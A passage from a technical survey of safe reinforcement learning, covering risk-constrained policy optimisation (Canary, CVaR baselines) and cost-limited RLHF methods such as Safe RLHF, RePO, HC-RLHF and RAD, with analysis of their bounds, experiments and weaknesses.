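| 108 | 15 | Lower the mean |

The second policy shows that the cautious inequality can restrict the agent more than necessary. If the policy's costs are roughly Gaussian, it exceeds 100 in about 0.4% of episodes, well within the permitted 2%. The agent still stops pursuing reward until the mean or standard deviation of the cost has fallen considerably.

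### The worst-case bound

Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's bound to the new constraint. After an update in which the surrogates satisfy both constraints,

G(π′) ≤ [√(2δ)·γ/(1−γ)²] · { (1/ε − 1)·A_max,S + 2d·A_max + (2A_max/ε)·[ J_C(π) + A_max/(1−γ) ] }

A_max is the largest expected cost advantage in any state, as in CPO's bound, and A_max,S is the same quantity for the squared cost. The first two terms in the braces account for the errors in the surrogates for J_S and J_C, and the third accounts for the error in J_C². The bound on the mean is the same as CPO's.

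The new bound is even looser than CPO's, since two of its terms grow as 1/ε. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, d = 100, a current mean of 30 and A_max = 0.1, the bound would allow G to reach 588,000 even if A_max,S were zero. At a mean of 30, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 110, but the constraint permits only 10.

A corollary covers the recovery tiers, using Cantelli's inequality in the other direction. A policy certainly breaks the probability limit if its mean is above

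d + σ/√(1/ε − 1)

By the corollary, updates in the first two tiers avoid this region if σ is large enough compared with the surrogate's error. But a policy outside the region may still exceed the limit far too often. For example, with d = 100, ε = 0.02 and σ = 21, the region begins at a mean of 103. For the third tier, the proof shows only that the mean cannot rise by more than the surrogate's maximum error.

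None of these bounds applies to the published experiments, which leave the cost undiscounted, because the factor 1/(1−γ)² is infinite at γ = 1. The experimental results are therefore the only evidence of whether the method is safe in that setting.

### CPPO and CVaR-CPO, the tail-cost baselines

Canary's most informative rivals limit CVaR, one with a multiplier and the other with a trust region.

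CVaR Proximal Policy Optimization (CPPO) comes from Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*. It combines PPO with the formula that expresses CVaR as a minimum over a threshold b. Written for costs, its objective is

maximise J(π) − λ·( b + (1/ε)·E[ max(0, C − b) ] − d )

After each batch, the agent updates the policy, the threshold b and the multiplier λ together. The threshold rises if more than a fraction ε of episodes cost more than b and falls if fewer do, so it settles near the VaR. The multiplier rises while the estimated CVaR exceeds the limit. The policy update makes the actions in an episode with cost C less likely in proportion to λ·max(0, C − b)/ε, so only episodes that cost more than b contribute to the risk term.

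Ying and colleagues designed the original CPPO for a different purpose, to train agents that still perform well when the environment changes or their observations are noisy. They proved that the possible loss in return grows with the gap in value between the best and worst states. To narrow this gap, CPPO keeps the CVaR of the reward, not of a separate cost, above a threshold. During training, the agent resets this threshold to the average return of the worst episodes in the previous round, so the user can't set a fixed level of safety.

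CPPO got more reward than PPO on all five simulated robots, with ten runs on each. The gap ranged from 4% on Ant to 50% on Swimmer, but on every robot except Swimmer it was smaller than the spread between runs for at least one of the two methods. When Ying and colleagues changed the robots' mass or added noise to the observations, CPPO's advantage was clearest on Swimmer and Hopper. The results are evidence for robustness, but they don't test whether CPPO can keep a cost within a limit.

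*CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) presents CVaR-CPO, which is closer to Canary. CVaR-CPO limits the CVaR of the cumulative cost in a trust region update, includes past cost in the state and estimates the tail of the cost distribution from quantiles. Comparing the two methods therefore mostly tests the choice of constraint.

### Thirty runs on three tasks

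Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with PPO, CPO, CPPO and CVaR-CPO on three tasks, with 30 runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run fast on a limited energy budget. PointGoal is a navigation task, and in IcyLake the agent crosses a small grid of snow and ice. The permitted probability of exceeding the cost limit was 2% throughout:

| Task | Cost limit | Steps per batch | Total steps |
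|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 150 | 2,000 | 10 million |
| PointGoal | 100 | 2,500 | 2 million |
| IcyLake | 5.5 | 1,000 | 1 million |

CPO received the violation signal as its cost, with a limit of 0.02, so its constraint applied directly to the probability of a violation. Tangri and Calliess tuned only CPPO for each task, with at least 12 combinations of settings. The three trust region methods all used δ = 0.01 without any search, so the tuning favoured CPPO over Canary.

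Canary was safe in all 30 runs on one task and in 26 of 30 (87%) on each of the other two. The paper concludes that only Canary met the probability limit reliably in every environment, although CVaR-CPO did equally well on one task. "Reliably" is too strong for a method that failed in about one run in eight on two of the three tasks. With 30 runs, a measured safety rate of 87% is compatible with a true rate between about 69% and 96%.

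Poor tuning does not explain CPPO's failures. On IcyLake, all 12 combinations of settings led to violations in 32% to 37% of episodes, with a return close to the maximum of 1. Raising the multiplier to its highest permitted value changed neither figure, so CPPO behaved like unconstrained PPO. On EcoAnt, stronger corrections reduced violations to about twice the permitted rate, and still stronger ones destabilised the multiplier and ruined the return. This fits the theory that the tail gives too little information at ε = 0.02. It is weaker evidence that noise explains Canary's whole advantage, because Canary's constraint is also much stricter than a CVaR limit. Testing CVaR-CPO with a lower cost limit could help separate the two effects.

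The definition of "safe" is also weaker than the term "safe learning" implies. A run counts as safe if its violation probability, averaged over the second half of training, is within the allowed level. Violations in the first half don't count. A policy could exceed the cost limit in 24% of episodes for a twelfth of the second half and in none for the rest, and its average would still be 2%.

Tangri and Calliess report how much the violation probability fluctuates within the second half of training. They divide that half into 12 blocks and subtract the variation they would expect from chance if the policy stayed fixed. This measures stability late in training, but it doesn't show whether each update was safe.

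On two of the three tasks, the trained policies did not meet the Cantelli constraint, so their low violation rates were measured but not guaranteed by the inequality. Reducing the mean and variance evidently helped even when the agent didn't reduce them enough for the guarantee. The agent may not have reduced them enough partly because the small batches led it to underestimate the variance. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a batch in EcoAnt contains the equivalent of only two episodes.

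VaR-CPO, an earlier form of the method, had similar strengths in tests with five runs per task. Its version of IcyLake shows why a limit on expected cost can fail. Each tile of snow always cost 2, while each tile of ice cost 0.5 plus a 10% chance of a slip that cost another 10. Six tiles of ice therefore had an expected cost of 9, compared with 12 for snow, but an 11% chance of costing more than 15. The limit allowed at most a 5% chance of exceeding 15. PPO and a version of CPO with a limit on expected cost took the ice, and only VaR-CPO switched entirely to the snow.

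In EcoAnt, the permitted chance of draining the battery was 10%. With a battery of 500 units, the agents started from safe policies, and VaR-CPO was the only method that never drained the battery. With 50 units, they started from unsafe policies, and only VaR-CPO brought energy use under control while earning a competitive reward.

### Evidence against Gaussian tails

The original WCSAC and TRC assume that costs follow a Gaussian distribution, and Kim and Oh kept this assumption in their off-policy version of TRC. The Canary experiments provide direct evidence against it, because a Gaussian tail understated the risk of exceeding the limit by up to a factor of a million.

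By Cantelli's inequality, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the real costs can underestimate the probability of exceeding the limit by a factor of a million only when the limit is at least about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean. At that threshold, the Gaussian estimate is about 3 in 100 million episodes, while the actual probability can be as high as about 3%. Errors this large are therefore confined to policies whose actual risk is fairly low, though still far higher than the Gaussian estimate.

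The error determines how large a margin a method leaves between the mean cost and the limit. At ε = 0.02, TRC requires the limit to be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and Canary requires 7. TRC's margin keeps the violation probability below 1% for Gaussian costs, but the probability can be as high as 15% for other distributions with the same mean and variance.

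## Cost limits in the training of language models

In most of the tasks discussed so far, a program could measure the cost directly, as a number of collisions or an amount of energy. Nobody has a formula for the harm in a piece of text, so developers of language models train a second network to score it. The score can be wrong. It can also be negative, so a limit on the average score allows negative scores to offset positive ones.

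For a language model, the prompt is the start state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is an episode. The cost model scores the complete answer, so the cost return is that score.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers with a high predicted reward, while a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model keeps it from changing too much. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict when a single reward covers both. For example, the most complete answer to a request for criminal advice is also the most harmful.

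Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two goals. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness labels trained a cost model. For two answers to the same prompt, with y₁ the more harmful one, the cost model's loss is

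−log S( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log S( s₁·C(y₁) ) − log S( s₂·C(y₂) )

where S is the logistic function, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the answers in order. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the boundary.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most 0 for every possible answer. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead and used PPO with the Lagrangian method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies a similar procedure to models that also take images as input. It estimates the current cost with a moving average and divides the objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier λ does not enlarge the update.

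The 2023 experiments ran three rounds of the whole procedure on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, which human raters also found more helpful. The constraint does not explain the whole improvement, because each round also added new labels and the later rounds added adversarial prompts. Dai and colleagues isolated the constraint's effect better by comparing the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, all of which gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

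The limit is only as reliable as the cost model. In the second and third rounds, the cost model wrongly labelled about 15% of test answers when classifying them as safe or unsafe, so a language model could meet the limit on the cost score and still produce too much harm.

### Harmful answers under a safe average

A limit of 0 on the average cost permits no harmful answers if costs can't be negative, but if they can, safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose nine of a model's answers cost −3 each and a tenth costs +20. The average is −0.7, which meets the limit although one answer is harmful, and the Lagrangian method would lower its multiplier. If the nine safe answers became safer, at −5 each, the tenth could cost as much as +45 and the average would still meet the limit.

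Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, penalises only the positive part of each answer's cost:

maximise J(π) − λ·E[ max(0, C) ] − (KL penalty)

In the example, the expected value is 2, because the nine safe answers count as zero. P3O uses the same function but applies it to the average cost, so its penalty here would be zero. RePO's weight λ never falls. Each update raises it in proportion to the average positive cost, up to a cap.

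RePO sorts each batch by cost before updating the policy. It uses only the reward advantage A for safe answers and (A − λA_C)/(1 + λ) for unsafe ones, where A_C is the cost advantage. This rule is flawed because A_C compares an answer's cost with the critic's prediction. If a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and the critic predicted 5, A_C is negative, and the update can make the answer more likely.

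Peng and colleagues proved that their objective, with the penalty maximised over λ, is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most 0 for every answer. But a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so no model can meet that requirement exactly if a harmful answer exists. In practice λ rises until it reaches the cap or training ends, and once λ is at the cap, RePO applies a penalty with a fixed weight.

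RePO and Safe RLHF compared as follows on two small models:

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

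With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below 0, although 23% of its answers were harmful. With RePO, both models gave fewer harmful answers and stayed about as helpful as before. But RePO also reached a lower average cost, so a stricter limit for Safe RLHF might have closed part of the gap. The cost model's percentages probably make both methods look safer than they are, because the same cost model guided the training. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe, on a largely different set of prompts, but also ranked RePO first.

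### An upper confidence bound on the average

Safe RLHF treats its estimate of the average cost as exact. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a margin for error and a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest with the constraint

m + Kσ ≤ d

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured costs. K depends on the permitted probability of failure, p, and shrinks as the batch and the set of held-out prompts grow. After training, the model answers the held-out prompts. If a one-sided upper confidence bound on its average cost is at most d, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers may go back to the original model.

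By the theorem, HC-RLHF has a probability of at most p of returning a model whose average cost exceeds d. This guarantee assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. More data does not remove safety compensation. For the model with nine answers at −3 and one at +20, the standard deviation of the costs is 6.9. If the model kept these proportions over 4,000 test answers, the upper bound on its average cost at p = 0.1 would be about −0.56, and it would pass.

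The training constraint is stricter than the test because Chittepu and colleagues inflated K to allow for repeated checks on the same data. With a batch of 64, K would be about 0.69 and the same model would score about 4, well over the limit. The inflated margin therefore also discourages a wide spread of costs, although the theorem does not cover this effect.

The meaning of the cost limit is less clear in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons and omits the two terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Adding 10 to every cost would leave HC-RLHF's loss unchanged, so a limit of 0 may not match the boundary between safe and harmful answers.

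In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B at p = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. In another test, Llama3.2-3B was trained once at each of five cost limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest, −9 and −12.

### Two faults in newer Lagrangian training

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and the advantage of an answer is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation.

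Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the multiplier λ. Suppose four answers are equally helpful, three cost 0 and one costs 1. If the score is reward minus λ times cost, the harmful answer scores λ less than the others, but the standard deviation is also proportional to λ, so the advantages are 0.58 for the safe answers and −1.73 for the harmful one whether λ is 0.1 or 10. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how combining scores before normalising them disrupts the Lagrangian method. The paper's version of GRPO kept to its limits better in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, with no loss of task performance.

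*Safety as a Budget* (2026) deals with the same fault in vision-language models, and also with bias in the scorer. If the limit is 5% harmful answers and the true rate is 4%, but the scorer reports 8%, the multiplier keeps rising although the model is within its limit. If the scorer reports too low a rate, the multiplier drops to zero while the model exceeds the limit. The paper corrects the scores with an increasing function, fitted to a few hundred training answers labelled by hand or by a better judge. With both corrections, the harm rate on held-out prompts was 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under standard GRPO.

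### Objectives and limits for the tail

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses CVaR in RLHF to concentrate training on the answers with the lowest rewards. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes ε as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution after training. Both methods optimise CVaR but set no limit on how bad the tail may be. They also compute CVaR separately for each prompt and average the results, as SDPO does with start states, which understates the risk across all prompts together.

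The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model. One task rewarded only harmlessness, measured by a cost model's score with the sign reversed. At ε = 0.2, the CVaR of this score was −2.8 before training, 5.6 for a model trained at ε = 0.9 and 8.5 for one trained at ε = 0.1. The adjustable model also reached 8.5, although it had not trained at ε = 0.2. A user would gain little from adjusting ε on this task, since at ε = 0.8 the model trained at 0.1 scored 9.1, against 9.2 for a model trained for that level. Caution lowered the score more clearly when the task was to write positive film reviews, where the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79 at ε = 0.8, against 0.91 for a model trained for that level.

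Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, did impose a constraint on the whole cost distribution. Their method, RAD, is based on first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that every quantile of the new model's cost is at or below the same quantile for the original model. The constraint is

∫ w(u) · max( 0, F⁻¹_old(u) − F⁻¹_new(u) ) du ≥ 10

The weights w can be uniform or larger in the high-cost tail, as in a spectral risk measure. The distribution covers all prompts and answers together, so RAD avoids the averaging error above. A smoothed version of the integral provides a gradient, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint.

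The integral includes only the quantiles that improve. Suppose the original model's answers all cost 0, while the new model's answers cost −12 in 90% of cases and +50 in the other 10%. With uniform weights the integral is 10.8, which meets the constraint although the tail is much worse. Putting the weights on the tail reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one part of the tail can improve while another gets worse. The paper's theorem on spectral risk accounts for this by subtracting the deterioration, and it guarantees the full improvement only if no quantile gets worse.

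The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. GPT-4o-mini also compared answers to the adversarial prompts of HarmBench, which played no part in training. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method and weights | Safe answers on BeaverTails | HarmBench: safer / less safe than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
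| RAD, uniform | 92% | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 40% / 32% |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 34% / 29% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 25% / 26% |
| RAD, power | 96% | 30% / 21% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 28% / 20% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD consistently produces more safe answers than Safe RLHF, but its uniform and VaR versions produced fewer. The results for the CVaR version fit the theory best. It had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower tail cost, and its answers were less helpful. On HarmBench, only the power and exponential versions led by clearly more than the variation between runs.

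All of these methods need harmful answers to learn from, but these become rare as a model improves. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore samples low-reward answers more often than the model would normally produce them, so that rare failures contribute to more updates.

### Harm during training

In Safe RLHF, the reward and cost models score the answers that the language model writes during reinforcement learning. A harmful answer that no person reads hurts no one, so the cost limit matters mainly for the finished model. However, crowdworkers did label answers from successive versions of the model, and Dai and colleagues arranged regular meetings to relieve the crowdworkers' stress.

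An agent that trains on live systems can do damage during training, for example by deleting files or sending messages. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses GRPO, with a language model as judge, to train agents to use tools safely over several steps. The method can teach an agent to refuse dangerous tasks, but it does not make the training itself safe, because the judge scores a run only after it is complete, too late to prevent a damaging action within it. GRPO also needs several runs for each prompt, which would multiply the damage on a live system.

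None of these methods guarantees that every update meets its limit. HC-RLHF's theorem covers only the model it returns, and the multipliers in Safe RLHF and RAD react after a violation. The closest attempt comes from supervised training, where a model imitates given answers. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, wanted to fine-tune a model on new data without weakening its safe behaviour. For each example in a safety dataset, let Δ be the drop in the log-probability of the safe answer since fine-tuning began. At most 5% of the examples may have a Δ above 0.1. To get a usable gradient, the method requires instead that

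average of max( 0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1) ) ≤ 0.05

which is sufficient for the original limit. The expression simplifies to an average of max(0, Δ) of at most 0.005, so, as in RePO, improvements on some examples can't offset losses on others.

Each update changes the ordinary training step as little as possible while keeping the predicted value within the limit. With the settings used in the experiments, the correction has the same formula as PCPO's projection based on parameter distance. In theory the model never leaves the safe set, but this requires exact values of the constraint and its gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that noise from small batches can cause violations, and suggest adding a margin. The constraint also applies to fixed example answers rather than to what the model writes.

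In one test of the method, Qwen-3.5-4B was trained on school mathematics using data in which half the examples were harmful. It then gave harmful answers to 36% of held-out harmful prompts, compared with 35% before training and 64% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 17% to 27%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 63%. The method preserved the model's already low level of safety but lost much of the possible gain in accuracy.

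A guarantee that covers every update also requires a safe initial policy, but the models that Peng and colleagues trained began with average costs of 6 to 8, above the limit of 0. A model that refuses every request could serve as the known safe policy that OptPess-LP requires. If each refusal had a cost of −10 and each answer a cost of at most +20, a model could answer a third of all prompts from the start of training and refuse the rest while keeping its average cost at or below 0. None of these methods uses such a mixture, and it would still limit only the average cost.
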